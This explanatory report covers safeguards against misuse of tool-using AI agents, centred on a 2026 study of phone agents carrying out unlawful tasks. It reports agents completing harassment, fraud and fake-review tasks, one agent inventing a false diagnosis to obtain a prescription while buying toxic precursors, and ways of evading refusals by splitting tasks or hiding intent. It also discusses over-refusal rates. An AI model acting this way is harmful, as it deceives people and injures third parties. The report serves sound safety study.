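# Simple safeguards against misuse of tool-using AI agents, and their limits against covert harm

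## Background: agents, misuse and where a safeguard can act

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a phone screen, a command line or an email account, over many steps. There is no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses the working definition of a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. Most users want help with everyday tasks like buying groceries, making bookings or tidying an inbox, but some want to hurt or cheat somebody, and an agent that does what users ask will do that too unless something stops it.

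Misuse here means a user deliberately directing an agent to do something unlawful or harmful to others. A developer with little time or money can still add some simple safeguards against it. A safety prompt is text in the agent's standing instructions that tells it to refuse harmful tasks. A self-check is a second pass in which the model judges its own output before continuing. A request classifier is a separate model or program that labels a request harmful or harmless before the agent acts. A confirmation step holds an action until a person approves it.

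### The agent loop

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss. The model starts with a block of text that holds its standing instructions, a list of the tools it may use, and the request. It chooses a first action, reading today's calendar, and writes it out as a tool call. A language model can only produce text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model reads the appointments and writes a second call, to the email tool, with the boss's address and a message. The harness sends the email and reports success, and the model stops because the task is done.

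On longer tasks, an agent repeats the same cycle (read the situation, choose an action, call a tool, read the result) dozens or hundreds of times. Its trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one session.

An agent writes every action as text before anything happens in the world, so software or a person could always hold it back at that point. The loop also has a weakness, because results enter the same text as the instructions. Anyone who can add an entry to the user's calendar can therefore insert text for the model to read.

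### Misuse, hijacking and error

The email task can go wrong because the user means harm, for example by asking the agent to send the boss a threat. It can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which an outsider hides a line in a meeting invitation telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the agent mistakes the line for an instruction. Or the agent can make a mistake when nobody means harm, such as sending the schedule to the wrong person. An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a more serious example in which a user asks for a clean desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. A model that pursues its own aim against the user's wishes also belongs with these failures, because the problem starts in the model.

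OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that works in a web browser, sorts the same cases by whether the user, the website or the model is "misaligned". The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, keeps this division. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists its sources of risk as third-party manipulation, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers.

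A case counts as misuse only when the harm comes from the user. The term "prompt injection" can obscure this, because many writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, also use "direct" prompt injection for text a user types to override the agent's rules. "Prompt injection" is more useful when it covers only text from outsiders, since the user is then always a victim.

Which defences make sense depends on whether the user intends the harm. If the agent shows its user each email before sending it, a user who never wanted the inbox forwarded will probably notice the hijack, but a user who dictated a threat will approve it. Good results against prompt injection are therefore weak evidence that a defence works against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum separates the two subjects for a related reason. Its brief covers attacks on agents and accidents, and excludes malicious actors who use agents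 to mount cyberattacks.

### Overt and covert misuse

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, examine misuse of phone-operating agents, including online harassment and the manipulation of reviews. Harassment can be overt misuse, where the harm is plain from the request itself, as when a user tells an agent to message a former partner and threaten violence. Review manipulation can be covert misuse, where each request or action looks ordinary and the harm cannot be seen from it alone. For example, a user might ask for a short, warm review of a neighbourhood restaurant, with a remark about the soup, when the request is one of two hundred and none of the supposed diners has eaten there.

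Agents refuse overtly harmful tasks more often than covert ones, as one would expect if refusal depends mostly on wording. But covert tasks can also cause serious harm. A slow fraud, for example, may do so without any message as openly hostile as a threat.

The harm can be hidden in the user's *intent*. A friend planning a surprise and a stalker could use the same words to ask when a certain person leaves work. It can be hidden in the *sequence*, when a user divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and combines the results out of the agent's sight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists such split tasks among the known ways of getting past a model's refusals. The harm can also be hidden in the *context*, meaning facts about the world that the request leaves out. A birthday greeting seems harmless unless one knows that a court has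 forbidden the sender to contact the recipient. Finally, the harm can be hidden in the *scale*, as with the reviews, where two hundred copies deceive a town although a single copy would be trivial.

Real cases combine these. The reviews, for example, involve dishonest intent as well as a large number. Distinguishing them is still useful because each requires different evidence. Detecting scale requires a count, and detecting sequence requires a memory of earlier requests. A court order is found only if somebody looks it up, and intent may leave no trace. Whether a harm counts as covert also depends on how much the observer can see. The harm would be obvious to anyone who could see all two hundred review requests in one list.

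### Where a safeguard can act

Between a user's bad idea and its effect on somebody else there are seven places to interfere, and no single party holds them all.

The developer, the company that makes the model, controls its *training*. Developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and train it to resist known tricks. The effects of this training carry over into every product that uses the model. But at this stage the developer can't see actual users or requests and has to guess what people will ask. Bengio and colleagues describe a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards and developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

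The *instructions* come from the deployer, the business that builds a product on the model and offers it to users. They can include a safety prompt. It is only a few lines long, and the deployer can change it in a minute. But the deployer writes it before any user arrives, so it has to describe harm in general terms and rely on the model to recognise specific cases. Someone who builds an agent for malicious purposes also writes its instructions, and will leave the safety prompt out.

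The deployer can screen a *request* when it comes in, and so can the provider, the company that serves the model and can see its inputs and outputs. The developer, provider and deployer are often one firm. A request classifier has access to the user's wording, and perhaps the earlier conversation, but not to the pages the agent will later open or the messages it will write. That is enough information to judge the threat, but not the review.

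Each *action* then passes through the harness, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. Whoever runs the harness, usually the deployer, can see which tool the agent is about to use, who the recipient is, how much money is involved and what text will be sent. A self-check or a confirmation step can be added here, as can blunter controls, such as taking a tool away or running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot reach the rest of the system. OpenAI designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and barred it from buying or selling stocks. However, checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful plan, because the plan may contain no single action worth stopping.

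A deployer or provider who keeps the whole *session* can judge the trajectory, and may notice when individually harmless steps add up to harm. With *account*-level monitoring, the provider judges a user by many sessions together and can then close the account. Deployers can do the same for their own customers. This monitoring reduces users' privacy. It can also miss misuse that a user spreads across several accounts, or across several companies, since each provider sees only its own traffic.

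The last place a safeguard can act is the *outside platform*, meaning the shop, bank, mail service or review site on which the agent acts. Its operator never sees what the user asked the agent to do, but it does see everything that arrives from every account and every brand of agent. A review site may therefore be the only party able to notice two hundred new favourable reviews of the same soup. The operator also knows things about its customers that no AI company does.

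Safeguards later in this list, which runs from training to platform, draw on more information but act later. A classifier can stop the first threat before the agent has done anything. Account-level monitoring needs a history, and by the time one exists, some of the reviews are already up. This is a reason to use safeguards at several points at once, as large providers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines alignment training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, and calls this defence in depth. A small business that rents a model has fewer options, because it controls the instructions, the request, the actions and its own logs, but not the training.

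### Open-weight models

Much of this assumes that the user reaches the model through somebody else's service. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A person who runs such a model at home is user, deployer and provider in one, and can switch off the safeguards meant to restrain them, so those safeguards offer little protection.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can trivially disable the filters. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to drop their safeguards. A provider can patch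 or withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. The developer also can't review sessions or close accounts, because no central party sees the requests.

Safeguards on open-weight models can still be useful. A travel company that builds a booking agent on one can add safeguards such as a safety prompt and a classifier, and these constrain its customers just as they would on a closed model. They do not constrain the company itself or anyone else who downloads the same weights.

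Two of the seven points remain available against that stranger. One is training, if its effects can survive tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reviews methods for building safeguards deep into a model and concludes that developers have yet to demonstrate them at the scale of the most advanced systems. Casper and colleagues see promise in removing dangerous material before training starts, at least for whole technical fields such as biology. This approach does much less for a simple disposition like refusing harmful requests, which matters here because writing a threat or a fake review takes no expert knowledge that a developer could have left out. The other point is the outside platform, which receives the review whichever model wrote it.

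Open-weight models are also too capable to ignore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best proprietary models.

### Four measures

Claims about safeguards come down to a handful of rates. Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 harmful tasks and 1,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented:

| Tasks | Declined | Tried and completed | Tried but failed | Total |
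|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 850 | 100 | 1,000 |

The *refusal rate* is the share of tasks the agent declines, which is 60% for the harmful tasks here. The *success rate* is the share of harmful tasks the agent completes, here 25%. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful requests the safeguard misses. It is 40% here, because the agent went ahead with 40 of the 100. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests the safeguard flags or refuses, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. An agent's refusal of a legitimate task is usually called over-refusal.

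In the 15 cases that make up the gap between 40% and 25%, only the agent's lack of skill stopped it. A more capable model with the same refusal behaviour could push the success rate towards 40% without any change in the safeguards, so a low success rate alone is weak evidence of safety.

Refusal rates also mislead, because an agent that declines everything scores 100%. For this reason, OpenAI's *o3 cua system card*, which covers a later model behind Operator, reports both refusals (higher is better) and over-refusals (lower is better). When misuse is rare, even a small false positive rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, the hypothetical agent above declines 60 of them and 4,995 legitimate ones, about 83 for each harmful one.

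All four rates also require someone to decide which tasks are harmful. This is easy for a threat but harder for the restaurant review, because the tester who invented the task knows about the other 199 reviews, while the agent sees only one. A "miss" on such a task may be harm that nobody could have detected from the request alone.

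## A worked example: phone agents with and without simple safeguards

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues at Fudan University published a study in which they tracked the misuse of phone agents on a real phone, from the request to the last tap, and then tested several simple safeguards on the same tasks.

A phone agent runs the usual agent loop on screenshots. At each step the model reads a screenshot, the user's goal and its own last few actions, then writes one action, such as a tap at certain coordinates or some text to type. It ends with a "finished" action and a short closing message. The agent can use almost any app the way its owner would, even if the app's maker offers no connection for outside software. This includes functions that often exist only on phones. For example, the web version of Douyin, a Chinese video app, has no direct messages and no way to take part in livestreams.

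### How the study defined and tested misuse

Testers usually decide for themselves which tasks are harmful, but Sun and colleagues based the decision on law. They counted a task as misuse if and only if the result of completing it would break one of a fixed set of rules from six Chinese laws and administrative regulations. They then extracted by hand 144 "seed" tasks, each with the reason it is unlawful, from 34 official sources that describe real violations.

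Many of the official descriptions were too vague for an agent to act on. One might mention only that somebody had exposed a person's private details online. The researchers filled in the content, app and app function by hand after DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025, refused to do so for 71 of 100 samples. They then used a language model to combine the seeds with the functions of 27 everyday apps, which produced 2,400 candidate instructions. Human reviewers kept the 1,381 that an agent could carry out and that still matched the original violation.

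The tasks fall into six categories. Harassment and abuse is the largest, at 38.1%. False information makes up 17.5%, unfair competition (fake reviews, fake traffic, mass reporting of a rival) 15.8%, "social polarization" 11.6%, fraud and scams 11.5%, and illegal or regulated activities (such as buying prescription drugs) 5.4%.

A legal definition avoids arguments about individual tasks, but it also reflects the lawmakers' views. The polarization category includes arguing against marriage or having children, and promoting "lying flat", a Chinese expression for opting out of the pressure to achieve. In many countries, refusing to help with such a post would be over-refusal, so a perfect score on this benchmark would not be ideal everywhere. Still, the category makes up only about one task in nine, too few to explain the low refusal rates the study found.

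The benchmark also includes two kinds of harm that the researchers call emergent, because no single action contains them. One comes from repetition. Liking a post or reporting an account is harmless, but doing it in bulk can deceive or silence people. The other comes from context, as when a comment that no face has been detected, which would be an innocent technical remark elsewhere, is posted in a real person's livestream. These correspond to scale and context in the previous section.

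The researchers ran three tests, each more realistic and resource-intensive than the last. In the first, the model receives an instruction and a picture of the phone's home screen and chooses a single action. This shows only whether the model refuses immediately, but it requires few enough resources to run on all 1,381 tasks.

For the second test, the researchers picked one variant of each of the 144 seeds at random, performed the task by hand, and recorded every screen and action. The model sees the recorded screens one by one and must choose the same action as the person each time. A single mismatch ends the attempt. This is strict, because most tasks have several valid routes and the recording contains only one.

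For the third test, the researchers ran five of the nine models on a physical phone with real apps, using 50 of the 144 tasks and allowing up to 30 steps. A person had to approve each action before the phone carried it out, and blocked the final harmful one. For example, if an agent had typed an abusive comment and tried to tap "send", the researchers logged the tap but did not execute it. On tasks that involved repetition, they reset the screen so that the agent could move to the next target, and counted two relevant actions as success.

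The researchers identified refusals by checking the closing messages against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". They checked 200 cases by hand and found no errors.

The recordings predict quite well whether an agent will refuse a task on the phone, but not whether it will complete one. In 89.6% of the 250 runs that the two tests share, they agreed on whether the agent refused. They disagreed on the full outcome (completed, refused or failed) in 141 runs, and in 113 of those the agent succeeded on the phone but failed on the recording. Success on the recordings is therefore best read as a lower bound for success on the phone. This matters for the safeguards because the researchers measured their effect on harmful tasks only with recordings.

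### What the agents did without safeguards

The instructions were plain requests with no trick to get around a refusal. The table gives the results in percent. Each date is that of the model version or, if the version has no date, of the publication that describes the model.

| Model | Date | Refused at first step | Completed on recordings | Completed on phone | Refused on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
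| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 4.4 | 39.6 | 86 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 21.9 | 34.0 | not run | not run |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 37.9 | 6.3 | 6 | 76 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | February 2026 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 78 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | 2.2 | 53.5 | not run | not run |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 2024 | 0 | 29.9 | 96 | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2025 | 0 | 33.3 | not run | not run |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | February 2026 | 0 | 48.6 | 78 | 0 |

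The first four are commercial models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance. The others have open weights, as does the ninth model, a smaller version of GUI-Owl that also never refused.

On the phone, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed three. The five models averaged 68.8%, but the four other than GPT-5.4 averaged about 85%. GPT-5.4 refused 38 tasks and tried but failed at nine. On the recordings, it completed almost as small a share of tasks but refused only 38.2%, so it tried and failed at more than half. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, another paper on phone agents, warns against confusing refusal with failure and argues that a harmless outcome alone is not evidence of safety.

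All three commercial models that ran on the phone refused more often there than when only their first step was tested. Sun and colleagues attribute this to agents starting a task and refusing only partway through. With only 50 phone tasks, chance may account for some of the difference, but testing only the first response probably makes an agent seem more compliant than it is.

Speed and price matter most for harms that depend on repetition. A person needed 78 seconds per task on average. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B needed 58 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, at almost no cost per task. The commercial models took between 204 and 320 seconds and cost between about 4 and 22 US cents. A slow agent can still be useful to someone with bad intentions because it doesn't need supervision. The researchers count an agent as fast enough to leave running if it takes up to four times as long as a person.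 That threshold is a judgement call, and Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeds it by less than eight seconds.

Most commercial models refused harassment, an overt form of misuse, more often than covert forms such as fraud and false information. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks, and Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%, so both models rarely refused either kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks but only 5.9% of those involving false information. GPT-5.4 was more even, refusing 51.3% of harassment tasks and 41.7% of fraud tasks.

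Fraud was also the category that agents completed most often on the recordings, at 68% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many frauds consist of ordinary steps like sending a message or posting a contact address. Unfair competition had the lowest completion rate for most models, down to 8.3% for Seed-2.0-Pro. The researchers attribute this to the layers of menus an agent must navigate to report a rival or arrange fake reviews. If they are right, the low rate is little reassurance, because agents are getting better at navigating menus.

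### The prescription case

The study's title refers to one run in a separate set of trials. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to buy combinations of products that could produce something toxic or explosive. None of the three refused at any step. They found and ordered the products and pressed the payment buttons. The money left the account because the phone allowed payment without a password.

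One of the products Claude Opus 4.8 was buying required an electronic prescription, which the user had not mentioned. The model chose a false diagnosis on its own, used it to request a prescription from an online doctor, and completed the order. Sun and colleagues believe this is the first documented case of an AI agent obtaining controlled materials of this kind.

The model helped with a harmful purchase, which is misuse because the aim was the user's. Its lie to the doctor was a separate failure, because nobody had asked it to lie. It treated a check meant to stop such purchases as a routine form. The shop's safeguard also failed, because it relied on a statement the buyer could make up.

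The result comes from one run, so it does not show how often this would happen. A human reviewer also approved each action, so the case shows what the model would attempt and what the shop and the doctor would accept, but it is not an example of an agent acting unobserved.

Anthropic published its own results for the same model in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, each run with and without extended reasoning, the model refused 81.7% of the time, less often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic attributed this largely to the model being "more willing to begin a task without scrutinizing its potential harmful intent", which fits the prescription case well. A shopping list also doesn't look dangerous unless the reader works out what the products make together, which may help explain how a model with an 81.7% refusal rate could make a purchase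 without refusing.

In another trial, the researchers asked models to advertise concert tickets in comments on a social network. The agent searched for posts about concerts and left offers under several, adapting each message to the post. Here too, the instruction described something honest people do, and the model did not identify a possible fraud.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A natural explanation for this would be that the models don't know the tasks are harmful. To check, Sun and colleagues took the 144 recorded tasks and replaced the user's request to do each task with a question about whether it was harmful and why. They kept the standing instructions and the screenshot the same. For comparison, they added 144 harmless tasks from an existing benchmark for smartphone agents.

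| Model | Refused at first step when asked to act | Harmful tasks labelled harmful | Harmless tasks labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 68.8% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 64.6% | 100% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 60.4% | 100% |

Qwen3.5-Plus labelled 93.1% of 144 misuse tasks harmful but, when told to carry them out, refused only 2.8% of them in the recordings. On the larger set of 1,381 tasks, it refused 2.2%. Its reasons for the labels were also mostly right. The researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 5 against their own notes, and explanations for correct labels averaged 4.2 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 3.8 for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B.

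The researchers call this the Safety Awareness–Execution Gap and describe it as agents recognising harm and acting anyway. A more cautious reading is that the models can recognise harm when asked about it. Asking whether a task is harmful is itself a hint, and a model that never considers the question while tapping through an app is not, in the ordinary sense, ignoring harm it has noticed. If the models only fail to consider the question, a developer can gain a lot by making them consider it.

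To find out what happens inside the models, the researchers looked for "safety neurons". They gave the model 1,500 harmful and harmless questions in plain text, with no phone involved, and recorded how strongly each neuron (a single unit in the network) responded at the end of the question. For each neuron they subtracted its average response to harmless questions from its average response to harmful ones:

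$$v_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{harm}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{benign}}$$

They then kept the neurons whose difference was more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. In GUI-Owl this left 4,069 neurons.

Next they measured the same neurons in three situations that differed only in the user's message: judging a harmful task, carrying out that task, and carrying out a harmless one. The neurons responded strongly when the model judged the harmful task. They responded much less when it had to carry out the same task, and their pattern of activity moved towards the pattern seen with the harmless one.

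Sun and colleagues offer two possible causes, but the study doesn't decide between them. The first is that developers train these models to operate screens after safety training, and earlier research found that even harmless extra training can weaken refusals. The second is that the safety training, which mostly consists of questions and answers, doesn't carry over fully to tasks with tools. (Anthropic came to a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*.) The neuron measurements cover only GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, two small models trained for screen tasks, so they may not explain why a large commercial model behaves as it does.

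### What each safeguard changed

The researchers tried a safety prompt, a self-check, a request classifier and activation steering, which acts on the safety neurons directly. Their classifier receives only the user's request, without the screenshot or the agent's instructions.

The study tested the prompt, the self-check and steering on the 144 recordings for harmful tasks, and on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, for ordinary usefulness. The figures below are calculated from the changes it reports. For steering, the table shows one of several strengths the researchers tried, with times based on their average slowdown.

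| Model | Safeguard | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | none | 8.3% | 27.1% | 71.6% | 177 |
| | safety prompt | 27.8% | 16.0% | 69.9% | 175 |
| | self-check | 95.1% | 1.4% | 67.3% | 471 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | none | 2.8% | 53.5% | 74.1% | 413 |
| | safety prompt | 14.6% | 41.0% | 71.5% | 392 |
| | self-check | 88.2% | 7.6% | 75.0% | 1,120 |
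| AutoGLM-Phone | none | 0% | 29.9% | 68.1% | 67 |
| | safety prompt | 0% | 32.6% | 68.1% | 73 |
| | self-check | 4.9% | 26.4% | 59.5% | 169 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | none | 0% | 48.6% | 61.2% | 45 |
| | safety prompt | 0% | 52.1% | 57.8% | 57 |
| | self-check | 47.9% | 8.3% | 56.0% | 155 |
| | steering | 65.3% | 5.2% | 58.1% | 49 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | none | 0% | 33.3% | 30.2% | 30 |
| | safety prompt | 0% | 35.4% | 31.1% | 32 |
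| | self-check | 28.5% | 8.3% | 23.3% | 74 |
| | steering | 61.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% | 31 |

The safety prompt adds almost no overhead but achieves little. It helped the two large models somewhat, but even with it Seed-2.0-Pro refused only slightly more than a quarter of the harmful tasks. The three small models refused no more tasks than before and completed slightly more of them, presumably by chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that every type of defence they tried reduces misuse, but in their own results the safety prompt did not reduce misuse of the small models.

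The self-check is far more effective. It raised Seed-2.0-Pro's refusal rate from 8.3% to 95.1%, and the agent completed only two of the 144 harmful tasks. But the agent took about 2.7 times as long and used about 2.7 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The recognition gap may explain why the self-check works, since these models are much better at answering questions about harm than at raising them unprompted. The self-check asks the model such a question, while a safety prompt leaves it in the middle of doing a task.

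The researchers write that neither the prompt nor the self-check substantially improves refusals in small models. That is true of AutoGLM-Phone but seems too strong for the other two. The self-check raised GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's refusal rate from zero to almost half and cut its completed harmful tasks from 48.6% to 8.3%. It also lowered the small models' usefulness by five to nine points. One AndroidWorld task is worth 0.9 points, so differences of about a point mean nothing here, and the apparent gain for Qwen3.5-Plus is a single extra task.

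Steering works only for someone who can reach inside the model. Just before the model writes the first piece of its output, the provider nudges each safety neuron in the direction that harmful questions had pushed it:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + \alpha\,\hat{v}_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's normal response, $\hat{v}_i$ is its share of the safety direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table uses $\alpha = 0.3$. Stronger settings reduced harmful completions further in both models, to 1.8% for UI-TARS at 0.35, but lowered usefulness a little more. Tasks took 5.7% longer on average with UI-TARS and 9.8% longer with GUI-Owl. On these two models, steering does better than the self-check on every measure in the table. The steering results also make the neuron explanation more credible, because changing the neurons changed the behaviour. But the agents still didn't refuse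 about a third of harmful tasks, and a business that rents a closed model can't use the method.

The classifier has separate results, on the 144 harmful tasks and the 144 harmless ones from the recognition test:

| Classifier | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmful tasks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 3.5% |

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 2026 model that is tiny by current standards at under a billion parameters, caught every harmful task, while the large GPT-5.4 missed five. The study recommends this safeguard as the best compromise between cost, performance and ease of use. That is reasonable, because the classifier reads a short request once, before the agent starts, while a self-check adds reasoning to the agent's work. But the researchers publish no time or token figures for the classifier, and they don't report how an agent performs on ordinary tasks with the classifier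 in front of it. Wrongly flagging one harmless request in ten would be a serious problem for a service whose users are nearly all honest.

The GPT-5.4 row also has a small inconsistency. Its two error rates imply an accuracy of about 93.8%, but the study gives 92.6%. The difference wouldn't change the choice of safeguard.

### Whether covert harms remain unsolved

In the abstract, Sun and colleagues write that simple safeguards curb overt misuse, while covert misuse such as coordinated review manipulation and fake traffic "remain largely unsolved". The results by category support a similar claim about agents without safeguards. But the published results for the safeguards are not broken down by category, so no table shows them working on harassment and failing on fake reviews.

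On this benchmark, however, two of the simple safeguards worked on most of the covert tasks. The study classes four of its categories as covert: fraud, unfair competition, false information and polarization. Together they make up 56% of the tasks, or about 81 out of 144. Qwen3.5-0.8B caught every harmful task, including the covert ones. GPT-5.4 missed five harmful tasks, so even if all five were covert, it caught about 94% of the covert ones. With the self-check, Seed-2.0-Pro failed to refuse seven harmful tasks, so in the worst case it refused about 91% of the covert ones.

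The classifier's results don't show that simple safeguards would catch covert harm in practice. The classifier saw only the user's words. If it could tell from them that a task was harmful, then the harm was visible in the request, and the task was not covert in this report's sense. Sun and colleagues use the word more loosely. In their covert tasks, the operation looks ordinary (sending a message, posting a review), but the violation shows in the content the user supplies and the intent behind it. For example, an instruction to send somebody a fraudster's script includes the script, so the classifier can check it.

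The way the researchers built the tasks makes this likely. They started from known violations, filled in the incriminating details, and kept only instructions that still matched the reason for the violation. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels for a test set, but it favours instructions that reveal their purpose. A real manipulator has no reason to reveal it. For example, none of the two hundred requests for a restaurant review would mention the others. In the benchmark, by contrast, a task that depends on repetition is given as a single instruction to repeat something, and two repetitions count as success.

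The classifier may also have scored well because it reacted to the subject of the tasks rather than the harm in them. The harmless tasks came from a different benchmark, written by other people for another purpose. If the harmful set is full of comments, reviews and messages to strangers, and the harmless set is full of everyday phone chores, a classifier can score well by flagging anything social. Adding a few honest reviews, complaints and advertisements to the harmless tasks would help show whether this happened, because such a classifier would wrongly block them.

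*CORA* (April 2026), a paper on safeguards for phone agents, comes closer to this design. Its benchmark, Phone-Harm, has 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones drawn from the same distribution, so a task's subject is less of a clue to whether it is harmful. The benchmark still wouldn't settle the question about covert misuse, because each safety violation occurs by design at an identifiable step, such as a tap on "Send" or "Allow". This leaves out harms that arise only from many innocent steps combined.

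A direct test would use pairs of identically worded requests, one from an honest user and one from a dishonest user. No safeguard that uses only the request could do better than chance on such pairs. A self-check also has access to the agent's output and perhaps the screen, which might help with the livestream comment, but not to what the user asked for yesterday. "Largely unsolved" is therefore probably an accurate description of the problem of coordinated reviews, though the study's experiments don't demonstrate this, because they involved one phone at a time and never attempted to detect coordination.

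### Newer models

The models in the Fudan study are now old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of its tasks on their successors, but Anthropic has repeated its own test of 112 harmful computer-use tasks with each new release. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 93.75%, up from 81.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement came mainly on requests to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents. That is encouraging because collecting information can easily pass for routine work.

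The trend didn't continue. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a rate of 85.71%, the same as for Claude Mythos 5 from June. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in agent tests and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. All of these tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, so the results describe the models alone. The refusal rates are much higher than most of those in the Fudan study, but the tasks are different, and Anthropic chose them to represent its own rules rather than Chinese regulations, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to better models.

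Some of Anthropic's other tests get closer to covert misuse. Claude Opus 5 declined all 300 election-related requests that plainly broke Anthropic's rules. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually raised the stakes, it behaved appropriately in 91%. These tests used conversations rather than phone tasks, but as in the Fudan results, the model did worse when the purpose wasn't plain from the start. Anthropic also noticed that Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at recognizing how a harmless-looking task could be part of something harmful. When asked to write reactions to a debate in the voices of several invented people, it declined on the grounds that the result could serve as a template for fake grassroots support.

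For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added test conversations about influence operations in which the harmful work often looks like an ordinary job, such as debugging code, editing text or sorting posts. In one, the model helped with a social-media campaign's legitimate messaging but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Across broader tests of harmful requests, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

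## Telling the agent to refuse, and measuring what that costs

In the Fudan phone study, a safety prompt raised refusals somewhat in the two large models and not at all in the three small ones. It is still a sensible safeguard to try first because it takes so little effort to add. A developer who adds one has to decide what it should say, then check how many harmful tasks it stops and how many legitimate ones it disrupts.

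### Writing the prompt

The simplest safety prompt is a list of harms. AgentHarm, a widely used set of harmful agent tasks, includes one that names common categories of harmful request and tells the agent to refuse them, according to *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

A list like this covers a threat to a former partner, but it works less well where the same act can be honest or criminal, as in cybersecurity. A rule against "hacking" also blocks people who are testing their own systems. If the rule is narrowed to "malicious hacking", the agent has to guess who is malicious, and models tend to base that guess on what users say about themselves. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, an article from the AI security company Irregular, describes two prompts with the same instructions, to find stored credentials in a cloud system and delete the audit logs. Three leading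 models refused one and complied with the other purely because the stated purpose was different.

The paper behind that article, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), proposes deciding such cases by the technical content of the request. It rates each request as low, moderate or high on five criteria. The last column shows how Irregular's experts rated the credentials request.

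| Criterion | What it asks | Credentials request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | If the user is an attacker, how severe and how likely is the harm? | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise would the model supply? | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much would the user's security improve? | Limited |
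| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do honest users ask for this? | Low |

A business then turns the ratings into a rule. Irregular's example of a very strict rule allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The credentials request meets neither condition. Irregular warns that this rule would also block a lot of useful defensive work, and offers a second example that uses all five criteria in a decision tree. Experts make the ratings by hand, and Irregular expects that practical use would require automatic classification. A developer who writes the criteria into a safety prompt is asking the agent to make the experts' judgements itself.

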